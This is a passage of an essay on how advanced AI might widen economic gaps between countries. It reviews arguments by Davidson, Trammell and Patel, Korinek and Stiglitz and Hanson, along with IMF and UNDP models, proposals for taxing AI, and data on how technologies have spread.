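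The argument about leaks is persuasive for secrets inside a laboratory, but it doesn't cover products. A leader that sells its best AI abroad gives followers a tool for copying everything else. If it refuses to sell, it loses the revenue and may lose customers to a competitor. So replacing human researchers would not stop diffusion by itself, but it would make it easier for a government to do so, because the government would have fewer people to watch and could concentrate on what companies sell.

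Davidson's last objection is that such an effort would set a precedent. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might prefer not to start. Davidson gives four reasons why they might go ahead anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology might hold them together. AI might help them make binding promises never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop part of it from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing. But government power only helps a single country, and no country has half of world output today. A bloc of allies would have to rely on ideology or on promises, and the technology for binding promises doesn't exist yet.

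After considering the four objections, Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He isn't sure any country would make that effort. It would conflict with many American values and make Americans poorer in the short run. He can imagine a small group doing it after a coup, but he thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

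### Space, and a single company

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a country learned to collect the rest, and raw materials did not run short, output could grow enormously. Davidson treats this as a separate argument because it doesn't depend on larger economies growing faster.

Expanding into space might not change countries' relative economic sizes. A country with 60 per cent of world output might claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, especially if others could see that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. But space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 per cent of world output through better technology, then claims 90 per cent of the solar system's energy. If its technology later stops improving and the others catch up, they will still have only a tenth of the energy. A leader could also increase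 its share if whoever arrived first could take nearly everything, a possibility that Davidson leaves open. Much would depend on whether other countries recognised such claims or could contest them.

The Forethought essay ends with the question of whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which Davidson thinks it might keep for some months or years by buying up chips, lobbying the government or sabotaging its rivals. The company would then have to build more physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, than everyone else combined before the monopoly ended.

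He puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, roughly four times annual output. A company that began with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months left would need to double it every month to exceed that total, since nine doublings would give it $512 trillion. He estimates that capital would double in about a year soon after AGI, and at that pace the company would need nearly nine years. He later decided that the time should be counted from the end of a software explosion, when the company's AI would be much better and the doublings faster. That made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still thought it unlikely.

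A company would find it easier than a country to keep its technology to itself, because it has no domestic competitors to restrain once it holds a monopoly. But it would be in a weaker position with its suppliers. Davidson noted in the comments that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the next company to develop comparable AI. The commenter replied that the leader could buy ASML, hack it or hire away its suppliers. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene, because industrial capacity on that scale could produce weapons. These obstacles shrink as the doubling time gets shorter, so the argument depends most on the speed of physical construction, which nobody can measure yet.

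### Models of rich and poor countries

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, his formula doesn't apply, and a leading country's size would not by itself make it grow faster. The gap between rich and poor countries could still widen. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built a model in which this happens even though every country gets the new technology at the same time.

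*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models an advanced region and a developing one. Both produce goods using labour, ordinary capital and "robots", a term that covers AI and other new technology as well as physical robots. In the basic model, the regions differ only in total factor productivity, the amount of output they get from the same inputs. The advanced region begins 15 times as rich per person, about the ratio between the United States and low-income countries, and robots account for 4 per cent of its income. Robots then become twice as productive in both regions.

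Firms in the advanced region use more robots because their workers cost more:

robots per worker, advanced ÷ developing = (wages, advanced ÷ developing)^σ

The exponent σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with robots when their relative cost changes. Suppose wages are ten times as high in the advanced region. If σ is 1, firms there use ten times as many robots per worker, but each worker also costs ten times as much, so robots have the same share of income in both regions. If σ is 3, firms in the advanced region use a thousand times as many robots per worker, and the robots' share of income is 4 per cent there but only about 0.04 per cent in the developing region. Doubling the robots' productivity therefore makes very little difference in the developing region.

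Whether the regions diverge depends on σ. When σ is 1, both regions gain equally. When σ is 3, output per person in the advanced region eventually rises by about 39 per cent, and the developing region gains less. In a version of the model where robots replace only unskilled workers, the advanced region's gain falls to about 23 per cent.

Alonso and colleagues suggest that σ might be between 1.5 and 3, though they did not try to estimate it rigorously. They compared manufacturing in 43 countries in 2010 and found that a country with 10 per cent higher wages had roughly 17 per cent more industrial robots per worker. The suggested range comes from this and similar comparisons over time. These figures cover factory robots, so they are weak evidence about AI that people can use through a phone. The same data show that poorer countries can adopt robots quickly. Middle-income countries had about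 5 per cent of the world's industrial robots in 2010 and almost 24 per cent by 2016, largely because of China.

Investment flowing abroad can make the developing region poorer for a time. More productive robots raise the return on capital most where firms already use many of them, so savers in the developing region lend to the advanced one. With σ at 3, output in the developing region falls at first, and wages there take longer to recover than in the advanced region. In the long run, the developing region consumes more than it produces because it earns interest on its loans. A government that stopped money from leaving could avoid most of the early damage, but its people would give up nearly all of the long-run gain in consumption.

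In a model of trade in two goods, cheap robots can permanently lower output per person in the developing region. That region specialises in the good that uses more unskilled labour, and the price of that good falls when robots take over unskilled work. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price would move in the developing region's favour. This distinction matters more now than it did in 2020, because current AI systems are strongest at skilled work such as writing software.

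The widening in the basic model is also limited. Output per person rises in both regions in the long run, so a 39 per cent gain for the advanced region can raise the ratio from 15 to at most about 21. This is a serious setback for a poor country, but it is far below the 128 to 1 in Davidson's footnote. However, the economists doubled robot productivity only once, and a singularity would presumably involve many doublings. They also left out research spillovers from rich countries to poor ones and the chance that poor countries could skip stages of development, either of which could narrow the gap.

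A more recent model, in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026), drops the assumption that money can move freely. In the model, political hostility makes it more expensive to invest abroad, so investors send less capital to the country that trails in AI. Its currency falls, and imported AI equipment costs more. Firms that have already reached their borrowing limit then cut investment and hiring.

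The two economists measure hostility on a scale from 0 for fully aligned countries to 1, and put the current level at about 0.3. At that level, if AI tends to replace workers, the trailing economy loses the equivalent of 1.35 per cent of lifetime consumption and the leader loses 0.21 per cent. If AI mostly makes workers more useful, the trailing economy loses 0.92 per cent and the leader gains slightly. A third country on good terms with both sides can gain by passing investment between them, as Mexico does in their example.

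This would help Davidson's argument if it held up, because a leader could then cut followers off without losing much itself. But the gap comes from two assumptions. Toledo and Montes-Rojas give AI capital a weight of 20 per cent in the leader's production and 10 per cent in the trailing economy's, and they let the leader's firms borrow up to 75 per cent of the value of their capital, against 50 per cent for the trailing economy's firms. When they gave both economies the same values, both lost 0.42 per cent.

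There is also a problem with the arithmetic. The preprint puts the cost of investing abroad at nearly four times as much under extreme hostility (0.9) as under moderate hostility (0.3). Its own formula is

cost = 0.0102 × (1 + 0.0513 × hostility)

which gives a rise of about 3 per cent. Until the authors explain the difference, their estimates for extreme hostility, including a loss of 6.48 per cent for the trailing economy, deserve little weight. It is still reasonable to expect that firms with less room to borrow would suffer more when foreign investment dries up.

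The gap between countries could persist even if investment became cheaper. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) models a world economy in which countries differ in how much of their economy is in sectors that AI affects, how well prepared they are to use it, and how easily they can get the necessary data and technology. In this model, AI increases inequality between countries. Cerutti and colleagues expect low-income countries to gain less than advanced economies even if preparation and access improve.

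Skills may be part of the reason. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, are especially concerned about economies below a certain threshold of human capital, the education and skills that people need to learn and use a new technology. They recommend deploying AI in ways that make learning and implementation cheaper for these economies, rather than focusing only on access. They also want governments to check whether AI is mainly helping already capable workers and firms or making new technology cheaper for everyone else to adopt.

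## Who would receive the income if machines did most work

Better skills and cheaper access would help poor countries use AI, but they would not determine who gets paid for the work it does. Today most income in rich countries goes to workers as wages. Much of the rest goes to the owners of land and capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. If machines did most of the work, their owners would receive much of the income that workers now earn, and those owners might live in a different country from the workers.

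Suppose two countries each produce goods worth 100 a year at constant prices, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of local firms. Both then adopt the same AI system, which doubles each country's output to 200 and cuts its total wages to 20. One company sells the system, and all its shareholders live in the first country. Each country's firms would gain from using the system at any price below 140 a year, because it adds 100 to their output and saves them 40 in wages. The company charges them 90.

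| | Income of the country that owns the AI | Income of the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| One supplier, charging 90 | 290 | 110 |
| Several suppliers, charging 20 | 220 | 180 |

With one supplier, both countries use the same system and produce the same amount, but the first has more than two and a half times the income of the second. The second country still gains 10 overall, because the owners of its firms gain 50 while its workers lose 40. If several suppliers, all owned in the first country, compete and push the price down to 20, the second country keeps most of the benefit. Its workers still earn only 20, so they share in the gain only if they own part of a local firm or the government taxes the owners.

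The second country gains here because both prices are below 100, the amount that AI adds to its output. At a price of 120, its firms would still buy the system to save on wages, but the country's income would fall to 80. The country could also become poorer if AI lowered the value of its exports.

### Countries that sell cheap labour

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, fear that machines will undercut countries whose main advantage is cheap labour. For about fifty years, exporting manufactured goods was the most successful way for a poor country to grow. If machines can do the same work for less, customers will have little reason to buy from a country that has little to offer besides its many workers.

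In one of their models, a developing country has only labour. It sells labour-intensive goods to rich countries, which combine them with capital:

world output = K^α × L^(1 − α)

K is the world's capital, L its labour and α the share of income that goes to capital. Workers divide the remaining share between them:

wage = (1 − α) × world output ÷ L

Automation raises α, capital's share of output. Suppose there are two units of capital for each worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises by about 7 per cent, but labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, so the wage falls by about 11 per cent. The developing country's only income is wages, so its income falls by the same proportion. With more than about six units of capital per worker, the same change in α would raise wages, because workers would be so scarce that the growth in output would outweigh their smaller share.

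Workers' losses may be temporary. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and in this model the extra capital eventually leaves workers better off than before. But if production also needs land or minerals, which nobody can make more of, the owners of those resources may take the gains instead. If machines can replace workers completely, those owners take all the gains in the long run. Countries that export oil or minerals could still lose income, since AI might find ways to use less of what they sell.

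In the model, countries that own no capital fare worst, but many developing countries own some. Korinek and Stiglitz think China, for example, has changed enough to be among the winners. They worried most about unskilled work, but current AI is strongest at skilled work, so a country that exports office services might lose customers before one that exports clothes.

They also expected AI profits to collect in a few "superstar countries". An AI system costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy, so one firm can serve the whole world.

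### When capital no longer needs workers

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Machines used to need people to run them, so when the rich built more machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines and wages rose, while each extra machine earned less. Capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent.

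If robots could do every job, including building more robots, extra capital would no longer need extra workers. Its returns would not have to fall, and its share of income could approach 100 per cent. Wages could still be high. If output grew a hundredfold and labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 6, total wages would be ten times as high. Trammell and Patel allow that wages might be very high, but people who lived on them would receive a shrinking share of total income.

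The same change would remove the main reason poor countries catch up with rich ones. They have grown faster on average for about 75 years because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. Once labour is no longer scarce, investors have no special reason to choose a country with a large workforce. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital each had at the start. Factories might still spread to many countries, as Davidson expects, but the profits would go to the factories' owners.

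Natural resources would help some countries, though probably not enough. Resource owners receive only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in poor countries (about half in South Africa).

Even in the leading country, most people might not own much of the new capital. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the shares that Americans own in public companies, while the poorer half hold 1 per cent. Many AI companies are private, so it is hard for anyone but large investors to buy shares in them. A poor country's pension fund, or a teacher in Ohio, might not be able to invest until most of the growth was over.

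Automation may have begun shifting income from workers to owners of capital before modern AI. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) studied it as a possible cause of the fall in labour's share of income and the rise in wealth inequality in the United States over the previous forty years. Korinek and Stiglitz attribute much of the fall in labour's share to workers' weaker bargaining power, so automation was probably only part of the cause.

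Trammell and Patel's essay set off a long argument. Zvi complained in *Dos Capital* that people in such debates often leave their key assumptions unstated, and Albrecht (2026) tries to spell them out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* He agrees that capital's share of income could rise a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. For ever more capital to push it that high, each new machine would have to earn enough to satisfy investors, however many machines already existed. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return on top, each new machine must earn at least 33 per cent a year. Once the next machine would earn less, investors stop adding machines, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

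This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme outcome, but it is less reassuring for countries that depend mainly on wages. If labour's share of income fell from 60 per cent to 30, these countries' share of world income could halve even though labour remained useful.

Another objection is that today's owners might not stay rich. One reader, citing a writer called Beren, argued that fast change creates new kinds of capital that existing owners fail to buy in time, and that AI systems could own most of it. If so, buying shares now would not protect a country permanently. It would have to keep choosing the right shares while competing with better-informed buyers.

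### The Oxford essay on radical concentration

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes the worst case, in which AGI stays expensive to build and a few companies control it. If governments wanted growth and feared their rivals, they would free these companies from many rules and draw them into the security services. The companies would buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and other businesses. Once a customer had dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around AI, the AI company could raise its price and take most of the customer's profit. This is one way the fee in the two-country example could reach 90.

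An AI supplier could also put pressure on whole countries. If AI did most of a country's work, cutting off access would have much the same effect as a general strike. Carvalho expects developing countries to have little to bargain with apart from resources such as rare minerals.

In his account, the rich and powerful have supported schools, health care and democracy partly because they needed workers and feared unrest. With machines to do the work and watch for dissent, they might withdraw that support. The closest precedent he finds is colonialism, which destroyed the cultures of many indigenous societies as well as their livelihoods.

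He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and does not estimate its probability. The comparison with colonialism helps explain how much people could lose, but it is little evidence of how likely the loss is. It is also inexact, because colonial powers often wanted the labour of the people they conquered, whereas in Carvalho's scenario nobody needs people's labour, which could leave them with even less bargaining power.

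He also considered the possibility that AGI would turn out to be cheap, in which case every country could run its own systems and no foreign company could threaten to cut it off. He thought cheap AGI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. But he warned that a few firms might still dominate the services built on AI, much as Google and Amazon came to dominate services built on the internet.

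### The case that nearly everyone would gain

The companies that develop a new technology usually keep only a small part of its value. Trammell and Patel give the example of railways, where most of the benefit went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried. If several companies offer similar AI, each has to undercut the others. In the two-country example, this competition raises the second country's income from 110 to 180 without any treaty or foreign aid.

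Lower prices could also make up for lower wages. Someone whose pay falls by two-thirds is still better off if the things they buy become more than two-thirds cheaper.

Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that competition would last, because they expected the cost of developing AI and the data that successful firms collect to keep newcomers out. So far, several developers still compete for customers. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, the two countries where Korinek and Stiglitz saw market power concentrating. Competition between developers lowers prices for foreign customers, but most of the remaining profit still goes to those two countries.

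Prices would not fall for everything, because machines can make more tools but not more land. Owners of scarce land could charge whatever the new rich were willing to pay.

Robin Hanson made the most optimistic version of this argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He expected machines with human-level minds to double the world economy every week to month. Wages might then fall too low for most people to live on, but the wealth of those who owned real estate, or businesses that build or supply machines, would grow about as fast as the economy. "Any small part of this wealth should allow humans to live comfortably somewhere", he wrote.

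If the economy doubled every month, $100 in a fund that kept pace with it would grow to nearly $410,000 in a year. The owner would be better off even if some prices rose, so very small savings could be enough for people who have them.

The claim does not cover people who own nothing, since their wealth would stay at zero at any rate of growth. Hanson was writing about owners, and he didn't explain how anyone else would get a part of their wealth. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent own no shares. A person with $100 who lost their job and spent the money on food in the first week would then own nothing too.

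What people own also matters. Hanson counted the owners of real estate among the winners, but Trammell and Patel expect a cheap family house to gain little value, because it isn't useful for running robots or data centres. Many poorer households have most of their wealth in a house.

Hanson's claim is more convincing as a statement about cost. After ten doublings, the world economy would be 1,024 times its present size, and 0.1% of it would be worth about as much as everything the world produces today. Supporting everyone who owned nothing would be cheap, but someone would have to choose to do it. Citizens of a country with rich AI companies could vote for a government that taxed those companies. People elsewhere could not vote there, and their own governments may have little to tax.

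### Moving money across borders

Within a country, a government can tax those who gain from AI and compensate those who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that nobody has the power to do this between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens.

A country can try to tax foreign AI companies that sell to its people, but the companies can easily move their profits. Carvalho describes how a company can place the rights to its software in a tax haven. Its local branches then send large fees to the haven to use the software, which leaves them with little profit to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz would instead divide a company's worldwide profit between countries by a formula, though they warn that one based only on sales could work against developing countries.

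They also supported a global minimum corporate tax. More than 130 countries agreed on a rate of 15 per cent in October 2021, and many have since put it into law. In June 2025, however, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the tax's main rules, which makes it less effective for taxing American AI.

Trammell and Patel want to go further, with a high worldwide tax on capital that rises with wealth. They think full automation would make this tax more necessary but harder to impose. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country would hold twice as much as the other after around a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take no more than a year.

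Large countries have sometimes forced tax havens to give way. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to abandon its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report American customers. Trammell and Patel worry that such threats would stop working if a tax haven attracted so much capital that it outgrew the countries making them.

Albrecht thinks that even a worldwide tax could hurt the people it was meant to help. Savers want a certain return after tax, and if they can't get it, they spend their money. Fewer machines then get built, and workers who would have used them earn less. His objection is strongest during a transition in which most people still live on wages. It is weaker in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel have in mind, although they accept that the tax would slow growth there. A tax on land and other natural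 resources avoids the problem, because nobody can move them abroad or decide to produce less of them. But it could raise no more than their owners receive from them, which is now about a twentieth of income.

Another option is to tax AI where people use it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, and many AI companies charge by the token. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed a customer in Argentina $1 would owe Argentina 10 cents, wherever it kept its data centres and profits.

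This tax is only a proposal, and important parts of it don't work yet, according to the paper. Companies could under-report the tokens they sell, and outside auditors can't reliably count them without access to the AI system's inner workings. The tax would also miss firms that ran open-weight models on their own computers, since no one would bill them for tokens.

Another weakness of the design is that it would tax only AI services sold to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses to avoid discouraging investment. In the two-country example, every buyer is a business, so the second country would collect nothing even though AI had replaced most of its workers.

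If the tax did cover businesses, competition would affect who paid it. A single supplier that already charged as much as its customers would pay could not easily raise its price, so much of the tax would come out of its foreign shareholders' profits. Suppliers that charged only enough to cover their costs would have to pass the tax on, so the country would mostly be taxing its own firms and consumers. A token tax would therefore raise the most money from abroad where one company had a great deal of market power.

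The closest existing measure is the digital services tax, which many European countries charge large technology companies. Many of those companies are American, and the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop the tax. Irwin and colleagues think that a large group of countries could withstand such pressure, as the European Union did when it passed its AI Act. A small country acting alone would find it much harder.

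Companies could also promise to share very large profits before they earn them. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would commit an AI company to giving away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. The promise costs little at first because such profits are unlikely, but a company that earned them would have a strong reason to escape it. OpenAI adopted a related arrangement in 2019, capping its investors' returns and promising anything above the cap to its parent charity, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

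In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) look at what governments could do together. They use "benefit-sharing" for efforts to give more countries access to AI's economic and social benefits. The field is new, and supporters of benefit-sharing haven't agreed on what countries should share or why. Money would help even a country that couldn't use AI well, while computing power and training might let others build their own systems.

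Benefit-sharing agreements already exist in other fields, with mixed results. In global health, countries have supplied genetic material for research but often have not received the resulting products, including those needed in a pandemic. Governments also see AI as a military technology and don't want to hand it over. Companies see little profit in many poorer countries, and some of those countries lack the infrastructure and education to make good use of AI.

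The United States or China might share AI to win allies, much as they use foreign aid. Countries that accepted could come to depend on a supplier that might later change its terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij would prefer poorer countries to bargain together and use whatever advantages they have. India, for instance, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, so it could ask for better access or help building its own systems. A small, poor country with few paying customers has much less to offer and may have to accept whatever terms it gets unless larger countries bargain on its behalf.

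## What earlier economic transitions and technologies show

How much poor countries would have to bargain for depends on how far a singularity would push countries apart. Growth has sped up sharply before, most recently in the Industrial Revolution, and economists have estimated how long dozens of technologies since then have taken to spread.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson divides human history into three long periods of fairly steady growth, which he calls growth modes. According to his figures in IEEE Spectrum, the number of hunter-gatherers rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. After farming began about 10,000 years ago, the number of farmers doubled about every 900 years. Industry cut the doubling time of world output to about 15 years. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry sped it up about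 another 60-fold. Hanson estimates that each transition took less time than the previous economy needed to double.

Hanson's forecast that machine minds would make world output double every week to month assumes a third speed-up of about the same size as the first two. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by his own factors of 250 and 60 gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. Ten years earlier, in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) had put each speed-up at about a hundredfold and claimed only that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

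Two speed-ups are very little to extrapolate from, and the evidence for the older one depends on guesses about ancient populations. Critics questioned these guesses in the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's paper *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* If the world's population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up between the start of farming and industrialization. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low, and the population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is quite believable without any speed-up. Garfinkel found no clear acceleration in the population figures up to 1700, though he thought they were too poor for this to prove much.

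If growth accelerated gradually all along, there were no separate transitions whose winners we could compare. The industrial transition looks like the better supported of the two. Another participant in the discussion fitted a model of gradual acceleration to data up to 1700, and it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of the world economy growing as large as it was by 1820.

### Whether early adopters gain less each time

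Hanson used this history in a June 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, to argue against the idea that an AI in somebody's basement might take over the world. He took an outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out instead of from the details of the present one. In his account, early adopters got ahead in every transition, but by less each time. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more on everyone else. He therefore expected "only a moderate amount of inequality" from the next transition.

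The post has no figures for how much early adopters gained, so its argument depends on its three explanations: the economy now doubles in fewer generations, people have got better at sharing information, and they depend on one another over wider areas.

A group that farms better than its neighbours can outbreed them over enough generations. Assuming 25 years per generation, far fewer generations now pass in the time the economy takes to double than in the past.

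| Growth mode | Doubling time | Human generations per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 10,000 |
| Farming | 900 years | 36 |
| Industry | 15 years | 0.6 |
| A possible AI mode | 1 month | 0.003 |

No family will outbreed another in a month, but AI systems multiply too. If a company with enough chips could copy one in an hour, more than 700 rounds of copying would fit into a month, which would reverse the trend. Hanson admitted that this explanation was sensitive to changes in generation times, and he trusted the other two explanations more. The explanation also assumes that the first mover's head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, so that lags shrink as fast as growth speeds up. The two sides disagree about whether lags would shrink that fast.

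Better sharing of information is a stronger reason to expect a more even spread. When groups can't learn from each other, a better way of living spreads only as the people who have it replace the people who don't. Once outsiders can copy it, they survive and catch up. A trained AI model is a computer file, so in principle it should be one of the easiest inventions to share.

In practice its owner can keep the file on a private server and sell only the answers. A reader made this point under Hanson's post, adding that competitors could usually work out how farms and factories operated, unlike code on a server. Hanson seems to have half agreed. In IEEE Spectrum, the same month, he presumed that "strong security would prevent bootleg copies" of trained machine workers, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that sharing keeps getting easier. Security protects a particular system, but competitors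 can still learn how to build their own, and the general methods behind today's models have spread widely. His explanation works fairly well for methods but badly for finished systems, and the faster finished systems improve, the greater the disadvantage for a rival that has only the methods.

Hanson also thought that competitors who need each other can't easily push each other aside. This describes the AI industry now, with its specialist suppliers in several countries. The same reader again objected, saying that farming put nobody out of work and people who lost jobs to industrial machines found others, but AI could take over most of the economy. Poor countries would then have little to bargain with, as Carvalho warned.

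A finding in Hanson's 1998 paper strengthens this objection. When he fitted his growth modes to the data, farming was a substitute for hunting, while industry complemented farming, and he thought this was why the industrial transition was smoother. Factories still needed the food and fibre that farmers grew, so farmers could share in the growth, whereas farmers had much less use for hunters. An AI economy would resemble the industrial transition if it needed human work, but if it didn't, it would look more like the spread of farming, which was more unequal by Hanson's account.

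In another post, *Flexible Law Wins*, he expects the next transition to create large inequalities between places. He thinks that where the technology is invented matters less than people in the industry assume, that having the necessary inputs and plenty of customers matters more, and that flexible law may matter most. If the transition takes about five years, the new economy will not first grow large in a country that needs many years of consultation to change a regulation. This would favour the few prosperous countries that can change their rules quickly and leave out most poor ones.

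### The nineteenth-century divergence

Hanson's example of a mild transition was mild only inside Western Europe. Historians call the income gap that opened between the West and the rest of the world the Great Divergence. Average income in a group of Western countries (which includes Japan) was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000, according to figures cited in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017).

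The ratio of incomes in the West to incomes elsewhere rose almost fourfold in 180 years, though Western incomes grew only about three-quarters of a percentage point a year faster. That is just under two doublings. If output doubled every month, a country that started two months late would fall about as far behind as the non-Western world did in those 180 years. The late country could catch up by going through the same growth later, but after 1820 most poor countries did not do so for a very long time.

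In UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article that draws on a 2025 report with the same title, the United Nations Development Programme warns that AI could split the world again. UNDP describes a world in 1800 with "almost no income gap" between regions, where life expectancy was below 40 in most countries and literacy seldom exceeded 12 per cent. By 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead. (A ratio of 1.9 in 1820 is hardly "almost no gap", so either the divergence was already under way or the starting point was less equal than UNDP suggests.)

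UNDP argues that AI could repeat the unevenness of earlier economic transitions because countries differ greatly in how well they could use it. It focuses on Asia and the Pacific, where the richest country has nearly 200 times the income of one of the poorest. China holds almost 70 per cent of the world's AI patents, while about a quarter of the region's people are offline. Fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. UNDP expects the disruption to fall hardest on people with the least protection, and notes that women's jobs are about twice as likely as men's to be highly exposed to AI automation.

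These figures describe the conditions AI is entering, not its effects on them. One important difference from 1800 is that a new divergence would start from a ratio of about seven between the West and the rest. A further fourfold widening would take it to nearly thirty.

The US president's Council of Economic Advisers discusses the same comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The council is not neutral, since it also praises the administration's plan for American dominance in AI. It points out that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones for the past 25 years, so a second divergence would have to reverse an existing trend. It also finds that private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $50 billion into AI in the whole European Union.

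The council leaves out AI that could do everything people can, because it would make growth explosive and the world very different. Its estimates are therefore for a much smaller change than a singularity. The studies it collects put AI's effect on GDP at between 1 per cent and more than 45 per cent, mostly over about ten years. Goldman Sachs' estimate, which is near the middle, is 7 per cent for the whole world over ten years, or about 0.7 per cent a year. If all of that went to rich countries and none to poor ones, the gap between them would widen about as fast as it did between 1820 and 2000. An ordinary technology, far short of a singularity, would therefore be enough to repeat the Great Divergence if its benefits stayed in a few countries for long enough.

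### How long technologies took to spread

Whether benefits stay in a few countries depends partly on how soon the technology reaches the others. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. It also found that newer technologies spread faster.

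Comin and Mestieri wanted to know why poor countries had fallen so far behind if new technology was reaching them sooner. They used records of 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the spinning spindle of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. In simplified form, the curve that they fitted to each country's use of each technology is

ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology reached the country. Comin and Mestieri give b and c the same values in every country and let a and D vary. (The full version also allows for the effect of income on demand.)

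Use of a technology grows fast when it is new to a country and then slows, which bends the curve. Comin and Mestieri can tell from the bend how recently the country started, and that gives them D. After several decades the last term barely changes, and any remaining difference between two countries comes from a, which they use to calculate the intensity of use. Two countries could get the telephone in the same year and have the same D, but their values of a will be far apart if one ends up with a line in every house and the other with one in every village.

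They discarded implausible or imprecise estimates and kept about two-thirds of the total. The average lag in those was 42 years. The intensity column below compares the average country with the West.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Intensity of use (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
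| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Lags in adopting new technologies fell everywhere, but faster outside the West. According to Comin (2016), the gap narrowed so dramatically that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within very few years.

The gap in intensity of use, however, has widened. In Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend, non-Western countries use a technology invented in 1820 at about 55 per cent of the Western level, and one invented in 1980 at about 25 per cent. Across all 25 technologies, they put the non-Western average at 47 per cent. That seems too high, because the calculation appears to include the Western countries themselves. Without them, the average is about 36 per cent.

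In a model of economic growth that accounts for both how long countries took to adopt new technologies and how intensively they used them, the income gap between the West and the rest of the world widened by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual widening. Long adoption lags explain a large part of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, poor countries got new machines much sooner than before, but they fell further behind because they used them much less than rich countries did.

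Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use stayed low, but they mention several possible reasons, including a lack of complements, such as roads for cars, and a lack of credit to buy the machines. Some of these are results of poverty as well as causes of it, so the researchers have not shown that raising the use of technology would close the income gap.

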